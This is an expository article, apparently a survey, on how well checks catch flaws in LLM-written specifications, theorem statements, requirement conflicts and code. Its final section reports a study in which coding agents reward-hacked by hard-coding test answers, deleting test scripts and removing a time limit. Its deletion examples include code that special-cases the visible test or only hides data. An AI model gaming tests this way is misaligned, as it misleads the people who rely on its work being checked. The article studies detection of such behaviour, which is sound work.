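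The studies used different models and processes, so the gap between 96.4% and 35.6% doesn't mean that models write better specifications in Dafny than in Java. Faria and colleagues used strong models and put the tests inside the repair loop, so the loop usually sent weak specifications back. Misu and colleagues included older models such as CodeLlama-34B, and most of their specifications came from processes that stopped once verification succeeded. Their measure is also rougher than comparison by experts, and matched human judgement for 67 of 100 specifications.

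Testing a specification against altered outputs can miss a weakness when the function has few possible results. Suppose a function charges a delivery fee of 5 or 10 depending on a parcel's weight. If the test replaces 5 with 0, 3, 4, 6 or 7, and 10 with 0, 8, 9, 11 or 12, the postcondition "the fee is 5 or 10" rejects every altered fee. It gets a perfect score even though it doesn't link the fee to the weight.

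When Misu and colleagues gave the scores to coding agents as feedback, the agents wrote better specifications. On one benchmark, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, produced adequate specifications for 75% of methods, up from 60%, as measured on held-out tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, rose from 52% to 62%, but the share of its specifications that passed the verifier fell from 86% to 74%. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, so the verifier can reject a correct program that it would have accepted with a weaker one.

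### When the prover is the bottleneck

When specifications are checked by proof, the results can depend mostly on how hard the proofs are. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, had six language models write specifications in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, for the 164 short programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of the six at writing proofs, then had to prove that each specification accepts the correct result on every ordinary test, with an average of 756 tests per problem. The researchers also mutated the reference programs to produce ten wrong results per problem. A specification failed if Gemini could prove that it accepts any of them.

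The final scores ranged from 1.22% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 28.05% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But Yang and colleagues wrote and cross-reviewed a specification for every problem themselves, and the best prover they tested got only 30.49% of these through the ordinary tests. If the human specifications are sound, the check wrongly rejects about 70% of them. Gemini had 46 specifications accepted, close to the 50 for humans, so its low score may mostly reflect how hard the proofs are.

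The negative tests removed none of the 107 specifications that had passed the ordinary tests. Yang and colleagues conclude that specifications that pass so many ordinary tests are usually precise. The evidence for this is limited, because a weak specification fails only if Gemini notices that it accepts a wrong result and then proves it. This is easy for `True`, which accepts everything, but a subtler weakness could survive because Gemini did not find the proof. Misu and colleagues avoid this bias by giving credit only when the verifier proves that a specification rejects the wrong output.

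### Specifications that copy a bug

The Java and Rocq studies both used an already correct program as their reference. In practice, a developer usually verifies a program to find out whether it is correct. A language model that reads both the requirement and a buggy program may write a specification of what the program does instead of what it should do. The buggy program then passes verification, even though the specification is neither vacuous nor too weak.

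Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, measured how often this happens. They collected 1,403 human-written C programs for 500 programming-contest problems. Of the programs, 500 were correct and 903 gave wrong answers. Three models received the problem description and a program, without being told whether the program was correct, and wrote a specification for the verifier Frama-C. A faithful specification should make each of the 903 wrong programs fail verification.

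| Result on the 903 wrong programs | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails against a faithful specification | 222 | 235 | 219 |
| Fails against an unfaithful specification | 103 | 156 | 109 |
| Passes because the specification copies the bug ("misled") | 48 | 27 | 36 |
| Passes because the specification is too weak | 35 | 6 | 33 |
| Valid syntax, but not classified | 82 | 303 | 116 |
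| Invalid syntax | 413 | 176 | 390 |

For all three models, more wrong programs passed because of misled specifications than because of weak ones, but the exact split is uncertain. The researchers classified the specifications by turning them into run-time checks and running the wrong programs on up to 40 tests each. They called a passing specification weak if it let through at least 60% of the runs with wrong answers and stopped at most 10% of the runs with right answers. A specification that copies a bug can easily meet both conditions, so some misled specifications may count as weak. People who classified a sample of 150 specifications also found more misled ones (48) than weak ones (27).

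This method rarely accepts wrong programs but often rejects correct ones. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C accepted 33 of the 903 wrong programs (3.7%) and rejected 374 of the 500 correct ones (74.8%). Wang and colleagues compared it with HoarePrompt, which has a language model describe the program's state step by step in ordinary English and judge whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of 557 programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 6.4% of the wrong programs and rejected 12.5% of the correct ones. Wang and colleagues report worse figures for the formal method than those given here because they also count it as an error when a wrong program fails against an unfaithful specification.

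A correct program can fail verification against a faithful specification because the proof is harder. One problem defines a growing diamond of cells step by step and asks how many cells the n-th one has. The program correctly returns 2n(n−1)+1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C accepted the program immediately. When it was also given the problem, it wrote a specification that followed the step-by-step definition. Frama-C then needed a proof by induction that the definition and the formula agree, and it didn't find one. Across all three models, 22.7% of correct programs passed when the model was given only the code, compared with 18.5% when it was also given the requirement. A developer who selects specifications by whether the program passes will therefore favour those that repeat the code.

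### Defective theorem statements

In mathematics, a theorem's hypotheses serve as its precondition. If they contradict each other, any conclusion follows from them, and Lean's kernel will accept the proof. A checker can detect this by replacing the theorem's conclusion with "false" and proving the new theorem, as the model checker does with "grant".

Ammanamanchi and colleagues searched for such defects in about 10,000 problems from 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks. They found several kinds, which affect a prover's score in different ways.

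| Defect | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictory hypotheses | A problem in CombiBench requires that no number below N be a period of a sequence, but Lean can easily prove that one is | Anyone can prove the theorem |
| Missing part | The problem asks for an inequality and for the cases of equality, but the Lean statement contains only the inequality | The theorem is easier than the problem |
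| Wrong domain | "Positive integer" becomes "natural number", which in Lean includes 0 | The theorem covers a case the problem excludes |
| Unusual arithmetic | In Lean's natural numbers, 2 − 3 is 0 | The formula can change its meaning |
| Error in the source | A ProverBench problem swaps two variables in the solution of an equation | The claim is false before anyone translates it |

In the CombiBench problem, the period that causes the trouble is presumably 0, since every sequence repeats itself after zero steps. A reader would probably take the statement for a normal definition of the smallest period.

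The researchers' automatic checkers reported 4,833 findings, but only about 400 came with a mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a contradiction in the hypotheses. The rest are warnings, which may flag sound statements. For example, a checker flags a division if it can't prove that the divisor isn't zero, but it may miss that the variable's type allows only positive numbers. Several of the 13 versions are copies of the same benchmark, so one defect can appear more than once.

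Experts can misjudge a statement too. The audit criticises a theorem about linear maps for omitting the problem's condition that a vector space be finite-dimensional, which it calls essential to the result. But the theorem is true without that condition, because every subspace of a vector space has a complement, even in infinite dimensions. The Lean statement differs from the textbook problem, but it is neither false nor vacuous.

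Statements become harder to judge when an AI system also writes the definitions behind them. *Algebraic World Model* (Pan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that plays an unfamiliar puzzle game, works out its rules and writes them in Lean. The agent then tries to prove that a level can't be won within a given number of moves. If its rules allowed no legal moves, this theorem would be true but worthless. Pan and colleagues report that their additional checks can detect vacuous theorem statements, reversed bounds, and differences between the Lean rules and an earlier Python version.

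The agent can also support an impossibility proof with a winning route. For one level, it proved that no one can win with a budget of 18 or less, then gave a route that wins with 19. The route serves the same purpose as an interesting witness, because it shows that the rules allow a win and that the smaller budget prevents one.

Neither the proof nor a route shows whether the agent's rules match the game. The agent produced valid proofs in all six runs, but in two the minimum budget was wrong. It proved a minimum of 20 where the game allows a win with 19, and 47 where the game allows a win with 36. In both cases its rules left out moves needed to win with the smallest budget. The researchers told it only that a win with a smaller budget was possible. After more play, it corrected the rules and proved the right minimum both times.

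Listing the rules that a proof depends on can make such errors easier to find. Pan and colleagues put one false rule into a correct model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a move on which the model and the game disagree. It succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the model, the proof and access to the game. It succeeded in 29 runs when it also had the list of rules the proof used, and in 30 when the researchers told it which rule was false.

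## Finding requirements that contradict each other

The requirements in a document can each be sound but impossible to meet together. A check for such conflicts accepts the requirements when it reports none. Missing a conflict is therefore a false accept, and reporting one that doesn't exist is a false reject.

### Two rules for one valve

Suppose a plant has these two rules:

- The valve closes above 5 bar.
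- The valve stays open while the pump runs.

Let p be the pressure in bar, r mean "the pump is running" and o mean "the valve is open". In logic, where → means "if … then" and ¬ means "not", the rules are

p > 5 → ¬o

r → o

A satisfiability test asks whether any combination of values makes all the formulas true. A running pump, an open valve and a pressure of 3 bar do, so the test finds no conflict. But if the pump runs at 6 bar, the first rule requires a closed valve and the second an open one. Together, the formulas imply

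¬(p > 5 ∧ r),

where ∧ means "and". In other words, they forbid the pump from running above 5 bar.

Whether this is a conflict depends on facts about the plant that neither sentence contains. If a safety switch stops the pump at 4 bar, the forbidden state never arises. If the controller can stop the pump itself, it can satisfy both rules by stopping it in time, although nobody wrote that requirement down. If an operator runs the pump by hand, the state can arise, and then no valve position satisfies both rules.

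A better test checks whether, for every pressure and pump state the plant can reach, some valve position satisfies both formulas. To test a single suspicious state, an engineer can add it as a third formula, here p > 5 ∧ r. If the three formulas can't all be true at once and the plant can reach that state, the rules conflict.

Delays can hide a conflict in another way. Suppose the valve must close within 2 seconds of the pressure passing 5 bar, and must stay open for 10 seconds after the pump starts. The pump starts, and 3 seconds later the pressure passes 5 bar. Neither requirement has been violated at that point, but the valve now has to close by second 5 and stay open until second 10.

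Requirements engineers call a set of rules real-time consistent if every run that has broken no rule so far can continue without ever breaking one. The delayed rules fail this test, although they are satisfiable, since a run in which the pressure stays low breaks none of them. *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency* (2020) turns the question into a model-checking problem on timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. Preliminary experiments were encouraging, but the paper leaves large, realistic sets of requirements to later work.

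The original valve rules would pass even this stricter test. They take effect instantly, so a run that has broken no rule can always continue with the pressure low. To detect their contradiction, the test has to treat the pressure and the pump as inputs and check whether some controller could obey the rules whatever values the inputs take. Engineers call this property realizability.

### Three rules that agree in pairs

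Suppose a nightly job does three things once each, under these rules:

1. It sends alarms before it writes logs.
2. It writes logs before it makes backups.
3. It makes backups before it sends alarms.

Any two of these rules are compatible. For example, the order alarms, logs, backups satisfies the first two. But all three together would require the job to send alarms before it sends alarms. The rules contain no negation or opposites, and a check that compares requirements two at a time can't find the conflict, however accurately it interprets them.

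The number of groups to check grows quickly with group size. A document with 55 requirements has 1,485 pairs and 26,235 triples. A satisfiability test avoids checking each group separately by testing all the formulas together.

### Opposite words in different modes

These two rules have opposite words but don't conflict:

- In cleaning mode, the valve is open.
- In production mode, the valve is closed.

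Their formulas have the same form as those for the pump and the pressure, with one condition requiring an open valve and another a closed one, but the plant is never in both modes at once. A test that assumes both conditions hold together would report a false conflict unless someone adds this fact.

The table compares four checks on the three examples, assuming that an operator can run the pump above 5 bar.

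| Check | Valve and pump | Ordering rules | Two modes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite words about the same object | Conflict | No conflict | Conflict |
| Pairs of sentences, perfectly understood but without facts about the plant | Can't tell | No conflict | No conflict |
| Satisfiability of all formulas | No conflict | Conflict | No conflict |
| Satisfiability, also assuming that both conditions hold and that the modes exclude each other | Conflict | Conflict | No conflict |
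| Right verdict | Conflict | Conflict | No conflict |

The check for opposite words gets the valve and pump right only by luck, because it would give the same result if a safety switch stopped the pump at 4 bar.

### Classifying pairs of sentences

A developer can train a classifier on labelled pairs of requirements instead of listing opposite words. In *A transfer learning approach for automatic conflicts detection*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used two language models to turn each sentence into a list of numbers. A smaller network then compared the lists and labelled the pair.

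The ground truth was a collection of labelled pairs, some from balanced sets and some from sets with few conflicts. On one balanced set, the classifier scored 99.3% on F1, which combines precision and recall. On four sets with few conflicts, when most of its training examples came from other projects, its average recall across the two classes (conflict and no conflict) was only 50.0% to 67.6%. It recognised almost all the compatible pairs, so its recall on conflicts must have been between zero and about 35%, which means a false accept rate of about 65% or more.

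The overall accuracy doesn't show how many conflicts the classifier missed. In one test, it found none of the conflicts but still labelled 99.9% of the pairs correctly, because almost all the pairs were compatible. False rejects also matter when conflicts are rare. Wang and colleagues note that requirement documents typically contain tens of thousands of requirements. Even 10,000 requirements make about 50 million pairs, so a false reject rate of 0.1% would produce about 50,000 false alarms.

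The labels can also depend on unstated facts. In Wang and colleagues' example of a conflict, one requirement has a Java compiler compile "the software" and the other has a Python interpreter execute "the program". These conflict if both refer to the same code, but many systems contain both Java and Python code. *Natural Language Inference for Consistency Checking in Requirements Engineering* limits such classifiers to contradictions that a reader could detect without additional knowledge of the system, which excludes the valve and pump example.

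### ALICE

ALICE (Automated Logic for Identifying Contradictions in Engineering) combines grammatical rules with a language model. It splits each requirement into a condition and an effect, and each of those into a variable and an action. In "If the threshold is reached, the controller must limit the speed decay", for example, the effect's variable is "the controller" and its action is "must limit the speed decay". To compare two requirements, ALICE works through a decision tree of seven questions, four about their effects and three about their conditions.

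The language model supplies knowledge that a list of opposites lacks, for example that a car can be fast and big but not fast and slow. *Towards an automatic contradiction detection in requirements engineering* (Gärtner and Göhlich, 2024) used GPT-3 for this step. The decision tree also covers requirements with different conditions and incompatible effects, as in the valve example. But ALICE compares only two requirements at a time, so it can't find the conflict among the ordering rules.

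Its result can also change with the wording. Wang and colleagues report that filler words and punctuation errors can disrupt the grammatical analysis, and that the passive voice may lower accuracy. They also report that the language model sometimes raises false alarms by misusing antonyms.

### Asking a language model directly

A language model can also read the whole document and list the problems it finds. *Two Truths and A Lie* (Shefa, Salado and colleagues, 2026) tested how well ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic judge the quality of individual requirements without special training or examples. It didn't cover conflicts between requirements, so its error rates are only indirect evidence of how well models find contradictions.

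The main test used 13 requirements for a robotic arm from a NASA design competition. Three evaluators judged each requirement against nine quality categories, first separately and then together until they agreed. Each model then made the same judgements 100 times.

| Model | Issues missed (median) | Sound judgements wrongly flagged (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67% | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 24% |
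| GPT-5.5 | 70% | 25% |

According to the paper's abstract, a single model found 47% of the issues and wrongly flagged 11%. In the detailed results, GPT-5 found 47% and Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 11%, so no model achieved both figures.

In a typical run, Claude Opus 4.7 missed half of the ambiguous requirements and 89% of the incorrect ones, and it missed every unnecessary requirement in all 100 runs. A reader can often spot ambiguity in the sentence itself, but has to compare a requirement with the system's purpose to decide whether it is necessary or correct. Finding a conflict also takes information from outside the sentence.

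Shefa and colleagues also cite an earlier study that did include conflicts (Mahbub and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 looked for ambiguities, conflicts and inconsistencies in sets of requirements, and its precision (the share of reported problems that were real) ranged from 41% to 61% depending on the case. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the study is useful mainly as history.

### SAT-LLM

A language model can also translate the requirements into formulas and leave the search for contradictions to a solver. Fazelnia, Mirakhorli and Bagheri (2024), in *Translation Titans, Reasoning Challenges*, built such a system, SAT-LLM, from GPT-4 and the solver Z3. They illustrate it with three requirements:

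| Requirement | Formula |
|---|---|
| Admin shall approve the transactions. | Approve(admin, t) for every t |
| Approval of transactions requires access to the CMT database. | Approve(x, y) → Access(x, CMT) for every x and y |
| Admin shall not have access to the CMT database. | ¬Access(admin, CMT) |

As with the ordering rules, any two of these are compatible, but all three together are not. When Z3 finds the whole set unsatisfiable, it returns minimal unsatisfiable subsets, which are groups of requirements that contradict each other but would stop doing so if any one were removed. These subsets show the developer which sentences to revise.

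This works only if the formulas use the same names for the same things, because a solver treats `allow` and `permit` as unrelated unless a formula connects them. GPT-4 initially treated such words inconsistently, so Fazelnia and colleagues gave it translation rules for merging synonyms, expressing an opposite as the negation of the original word, relating specific actions such as "add" to general ones such as "modify", and splitting compound requirements.

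The researchers compared SAT-LLM with GPT-4 alone on a test set of 55 requirements for a broker system, with 15 known conflicts. Twelve of the conflicts came from an existing data set, and the researchers added the other three.

| | Conflicting pairs found | Conflicts among three or more found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 4 of 11 | 1 of 4 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| SAT-LLM | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.83 |

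The perfect result on larger conflicts rests on four cases, three of which the researchers added. Precision and recall here count individual requirements, not conflicts. The reported figures fit about 35 requirements that belong to a conflict, of which SAT-LLM found 29. That leaves about 20 that it could have flagged wrongly. It flagged none of them, but a method with a false reject rate of 14% would also flag none of 20 about one time in twenty, so the precision of 1.00 does not rule out a substantial false reject rate.

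The missed conflicts were of two kinds, and Fazelnia and colleagues attribute them to complex dependencies between requirements. In an Output–Output conflict, one requirement alters the result of another. In a Forbid–Stop conflict, one requirement stops an operation under some condition while another forbids it altogether. For example, one might stop trading when the market closes, and the other might forbid trading.

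The Forbid–Stop cases may have a simpler explanation. The translation rules turn "stop" into "not allow", so the example becomes

closed → ¬allow(trading)

¬allow(trading)

These formulas are satisfiable, since both are true if trading is never allowed. A person sees a conflict because a rule for stopping something implies that it sometimes runs. If this is why SAT-LLM missed the conflict, the solver correctly found the formulas satisfiable but, like the test on the valve, checked the wrong property.

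### Errors in the translation

A solver such as Z3 gives exact answers for the formulas it can decide. If it finds a set of them unsatisfiable, no combination of values satisfies every formula in the set. But it checks the formulas, not the original sentences, so its result applies to the requirements only if the two mean the same thing.

A translation error can create a false conflict or hide a real one. If a model translates "above 5 bar" as p < 5, the valve rules appear to conflict when the pump runs at low pressure, even though they are compatible there, and their real conflict above 5 bar goes undetected.

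*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (Tagliaferro, Guindani and colleagues, 2026) measures how often such errors occur. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to translate requirements for three robot scenarios into queries for a verification tool, and compared the results with 72 queries they had written by hand. The tool accepted 95.8% of the generated queries as valid syntax, but only 77.8% had the right meaning. Nearly one in five had valid syntax but the wrong meaning, so a syntax check catches few of the errors. *A Short Survey on Formalising Software Requirements with Large Language Models* (Beg, O'Donoghue and Monahan, 2025) reports that Req2Spec, an older tool that didn't rely on a large language model, correctly translated 71% of 222 automotive requirements from Bosch.

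Translation errors are most likely to affect conflicts among several requirements. If each translation has a 77.8% chance of being right, independently of the others, all three formulas in a three-way conflict are right only 47% of the time. The detection rate could be higher, because some wrong translations would still preserve the conflict. Still, the solver can handle large groups of requirements reliably only if the translations are accurate.

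### VERIMED

One way to find unreliable translations is to translate the same sentence several times and compare the results. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, did this in VERIMED, a system for medical-device software. They tested it on 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine.

1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translates a requirement five times, with settings that encourage variation. Every translation must use the same list of 85 variables.
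2. For each pair of translations, Z3 looks for a state that one allows and the other forbids. If it finds none in either direction, the two are equivalent.
3. If some translations differ, the model rewrites the requirement with the help of the states that Z3 found. The process repeats until all five translations agree, and a person reviews the new wording.
4. The model translates all the requirements into a single set of formulas, and Z3 tests whether the set is satisfiable.

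The comparison flagged 12 of the 64 requirements (18.8%). Two of the requirements set air-detection thresholds for flow rates of "0 to 200 mL/min" and "200 to 400 mL/min", and the translations differed on which threshold applies at exactly 200 mL/min. After the rewriting, all the translations agreed.

Translations can agree and still be wrong. If the model makes the same mistake five times, comparing the translations won't reveal it. The rewritten requirement may also have a meaning its author didn't intend, which is why the final review matters.

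Hall and Eiers had no correct formulas to compare with, so they relied on indirect evidence. In one test, a model translated the formulas into English and back, and all 64 matched the first versions. But this test starts from the formulas, so it can miss errors in them. If "above 5 bar" had become p ≥ 5, a model could translate that as "5 bar or more" and then back into p ≥ 5. The researchers also compared the reconstructed sentences with the originals, but only by a general measure of similarity, which such a small change may barely affect. They acknowledge that formulas can pass some of their tests and still miss part of the intended meaning.

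### What a consistent set can still hide

Z3 found the 64 dialysis requirements consistent, and found no requirement whose trigger was impossible given the basic facts about the machine. It flagged two as redundant, meaning that the other requirements already guarantee them. One of these requires the machine to enter bypass mode, which separates the dialysis fluid from the filter, when the fluid's conductivity leaves the permitted range. Another requirement keeps the conductivity between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm. The solver treats this as always true, so in its analysis the conductivity never leaves the range and the bypass rule never applies.

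In a real machine, a failed part might push the conductivity out of range, and the bypass rule exists for that case. An engineer who deleted the rule as redundant would remove a safeguard, so Hall and Eiers treat redundancy as a reason to review a rule rather than delete it.

The same problem affects another part of VERIMED, which answers questions about what the machine must do in a given situation. Z3 accepts an answer if no state satisfies the requirements, fits the situation and contradicts the answer. On 65 questions, it accepted 55.4% of answers without solver feedback and 98.5% with it. But if a question describes a conductivity of 17 mS/cm, no state satisfies both the requirements and the situation, so the check as described would accept any answer, including "do nothing". A developer can prevent this by first testing whether the situation is compatible with the requirements.

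Hall and Eiers also replaced each of the 64 requirements, one at a time, with a faulty version. All 64 altered sets remained satisfiable, so the consistency test caught none of the faults. Comparing each faulty formula with the original caught 63, but that comparison needs a correct original. The experiment never tested a set that contained both a faulty version and its original, because one always replaced the other.

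Even then, a satisfiability test could have missed the conflict. One original requirement is that the machine disconnect the patient and sound an alarm if the fluid is colder than 33°C, and the faulty version requires the opposite. Neither applies at 35°C, so a set containing both could still be satisfiable.

A solver can look for such conflicts by assuming that the triggers of two requirements hold at once and testing whether the whole set of requirements is still satisfiable. The dialysis document has 39 requirements with a trigger, or 741 pairs. This test would flag the two temperature rules, and also the valve and the pump. It would also raise a false alarm for every pair of triggers that can't occur together, such as the two valve modes, until an engineer added the facts that rule them out.

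## Judging whether code implements an obligation

Even if requirements are consistent, someone still has to check that the code meets them. For example, to check the obligation "personal data must be deleted within 30 days of a request", a developer has to connect it to particular functions, database tables and scheduled jobs, none of which it mentions.

### Five submissions

Suppose a company keeps customer data in several database tables and asks five AI agents to write the deletion code. They submit these functions:

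```python
# Unexpected names
def forget(db, person):
    for table in db.tables:
        table.purge(person)

# Empty body
def delete_personal_data(db, person):
    """Deletes all personal data within 30 days of a request."""

# Never called
def delete_personal_data(db, person):
    for table in db.tables:
        table.purge(person)

# Hiding flag
def delete_personal_data(db, person):
    for table in db.tables:
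        table.update(person, deleted=True)

# One record only
def delete_personal_data(db, person):
    if person == "ada@example.com":
        for table in db.tables:
            table.purge(person)
```

`purge` removes a person's rows from a table, while `update` only changes them. Each submission also has a nightly job. In "Never called", the job only logs each request. In the other four, it calls the displayed function for every open request. The company's app skips rows with `deleted=True` when it searches, so its users can't tell a hidden record from a deleted one.

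Assume for now that the obligation requires the rows to be gone from the tables. Then only "Unexpected names" is correct. The company could try five checks:

- A keyword search requires the words "delete" and "personal".
- A call-graph check follows function calls from the nightly job and requires it to reach `purge`.
- A visible test, which the agents can read, creates a customer called `ada@example.com`, files a request, runs the job 30 times and confirms that the app's search no longer finds her.
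- Held-out tests do the same with other customers.
- An LLM judge reads the obligation and the code.

| Submission | Keyword search | Call graph | Visible test | Held-out tests | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected names | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts | Accept | Should accept, but may not |
| Empty body | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Reject | Probably rejects |
| Never called | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects | Reject | Probably rejects if it sees the nightly job |
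| Hiding flag | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts | Accept | Depends on how it interprets "deleted" |
| One record only | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Reject | Probably rejects |

The keyword search is wrong about all five, while the call-graph check is wrong only about "One record only", because it doesn't analyse the condition on the email address. The call-graph check gets the other four right because it looks for the database operation that removes rows. If it looked for a function called `delete_personal_data` instead, it would be right only about "Never called". Tehrani and colleagues' reachability analysis of GPU kernels also accepts code that refers to the right function without doing the work. Even when it looks for the database operation, the call-graph check would reject a program that did erase the data, but by overwriting every field with blanks instead of calling `purge`.

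The held-out tests catch the special case for Ada but miss the hiding flag, because they use the same search as the visible test. A test that reads the tables directly would catch the flag. Keeping a test secret stops an agent from copying its answers, but doesn't help if the test checks the wrong place.

### Correct code that LLM judges reject

An LLM judge can recognise that `forget` deletes data but may still reject the submission. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models descriptions of more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. The tasks came from HumanEval, MBPP (another set of short Python problems) and QuixBugs (a small set of algorithms with known bugs, used here in corrected form). In one prompt, they asked only for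 a yes or no. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, they asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no.

On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct solutions when it only had to answer yes or no, 78.0% when it also had to explain, and 89.0% when it also had to propose a fix. Between the shortest and longest prompts, the false reject rate rose from 22.0% to 33.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 40.9% to 47.0% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But on MBPP, Claude rejected fewer correct solutions when it had to explain its answer (33.9%, down from 43.1%), and Gemini's rate on QuixBugs was the same with the longest prompt as with the shortest.

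This study used only correct code, so a judge that always answered yes would have scored perfectly. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) added a buggy version of each program and tested five models. The table gives the results on HumanEval.

| Model | False rejects: yes or no only | False rejects: with explanation and fix | False accepts: yes or no only | False accepts: with explanation and fix |
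|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 8.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 17.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 48.8% | 6.7% | 4.9% |

The longer prompt made every model reject more code, both correct and buggy. For GPT-4o, it prevented 4 false accepts but caused 77 extra false rejects. A company might still choose it if keeping someone's data would be far worse than reviewing code unnecessarily. On MBPP, the false reject rates were even higher, between 34.7% and 74.7% even with the shortest prompt. On QuixBugs, Mistral also accepted 40% of the buggy programs with that prompt.

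The exact rates are not very stable. With the shortest prompt on HumanEval, GPT-4o's false reject rate was 47.6% in the first study and 26.2% in the second. In the second study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 36.0% of correct solutions with the longest prompt in one experiment and 46.0% in another. Newer models may also do better than any of the five.

Jin and Chen sorted the models' reasons for 4,190 false rejects. In 48.2%, the reason was a supposed logic error, often with no example of an input on which the program would fail. In another 14.1%, it was a requirement that the description didn't contain. For example, a judge would make this mistake if it rejected `forget` for not sending the customer a confirmation email. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

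The models' explanations can mislead a developer even when the verdict is right. When the models correctly rejected buggy code, they described the right symptom at least 91% of the time, but identified the right type of bug only 38% to 75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark. These figures depend on GPT-4o's grading of the explanations, and GPT-4o was also one of the judges in the study.

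LLM judges can also accept code because of how it looks. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) found that longer variable names and comments vouching for the code made judges more favourable, even though the code did the same thing. The comment in "Empty body" vouches for its code by claiming that the function deletes everything on time. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) notes that studies of these effects often cover only one kind of bias or one task, so it is hard to say how often such a comment would change a verdict.

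### Changing the prompt or running the fix

The 2025 study tried two prompts designed to reduce false rejects. One has the model list the obligations in the description and then mark each as satisfied or not. The other has it describe what the program should do, describe separately what the code does, and compare the two. Neither prompt asks the model to fix the code.

GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of the correct HumanEval solutions with the comparison prompt and 72.0% with the list of obligations, up from 52.4% with the simple yes-or-no prompt. Each of the two prompts improved the result in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark, but the list of obligations lowered GPT-4o's result on MBPP from 63.7% to 48.3%. Since Jin and Chen didn't test these prompts on buggy code, the gains could partly come from the models accepting more code, whether or not it was correct.

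The 2026 study instead tests the judge's correction. When a judge rejects a program and supplies a fixed version, a filter runs both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o writes from the description.

1. If both versions pass and behave the same, the fix was unnecessary, so the filter changes the verdict to accept.
2. If the original passes and the fix fails, the judge has broken a working program, and the filter also changes the verdict to accept.
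3. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
4. If both fail, the filter goes back to the benchmark's tests alone and lets the judge try again up to twice. If that doesn't settle the matter, the rejection stands.

The filter lowered the average false reject rate across the five models from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval, from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP and from 51.0% to 24.0% on QuixBugs. No model's false accept rate rose by more than 2.5 percentage points on any benchmark.

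These gains depend on having good tests. A developer who has the benchmark's tests could run them on the code directly and would have less need for a judge. The result is therefore weak evidence about obligations that nobody has written tests for, where an LLM judge would be most useful.

The filter can also overturn a correct rejection. Suppose a judge rejects "Hiding flag" and rewrites it to call `purge`. If all the tests use the app's search, both versions pass and behave the same. The filter then treats the fix as unnecessary and accepts the original code, which keeps the data.

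### Held-out tests, file tracking and judges compared

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) compared three ways of detecting code like "One record only". They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and test files the agents could read, run and edit. They held out 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, without telling the agents. They tested Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

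The researchers counted hard-coding answers to the tests or changing the testing procedure as reward hacking. They put heuristic solutions in a separate class of misbehaviour, such as code that works out the answer for small inputs but returns 0 for all large ones because 0 is usually right. Human reviewers examined the runs that any of the methods flagged.

| Method | Honest work it flagged | Misbehaviour it missed |
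|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 4 of the 14 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed a held-out one | 3 heuristic solutions by Claude Code that passed every test, and a few reward hacks |
| Tracking edits to test files | None, if deleting a test file counts as misbehaviour | Hard-coded answers and heuristic solutions, which leave the test files unchanged |
| GPT-5 as a judge | 3 of 296 solutions by Codex and Claude Code | 2 of 12 reward hacks by the same agents |

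The four honest solutions that failed held-out tests failed only one each. Three were too slow, and one missed an unusual case. Rejecting them was correct because they were defective, but such failures are not always evidence of cheating.

File tracking flagged only Gemini. In at least five runs, it wrote a correct solution, passed the tests, and then deleted the test script, probably because training had taught it to clean up its own files. In another run, it removed the time limit from the script. The researchers counted this as reward hacking even though the submitted program would have passed the original tests.

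Nearly all of GPT-5's errors were on nine ambiguous problems, where the tests contained mistakes or accepted only one of several valid answers. On the other 145, it missed no known reward hack and flagged one honest solution. GPT-4o missed one hack and flagged no honest work on the same problems, although in Jin and Chen's experiments it rejected at least a quarter of the correct programs. The difference probably comes more from the question asked than from the model. A judge can often see in the code that a program reads the test file or lists answers to particular inputs, but deciding whether a program is correct means working out what it does on every input. A judge that looks only for cheating should accept an honest program that gives wrong answers, so it can't replace the tests.

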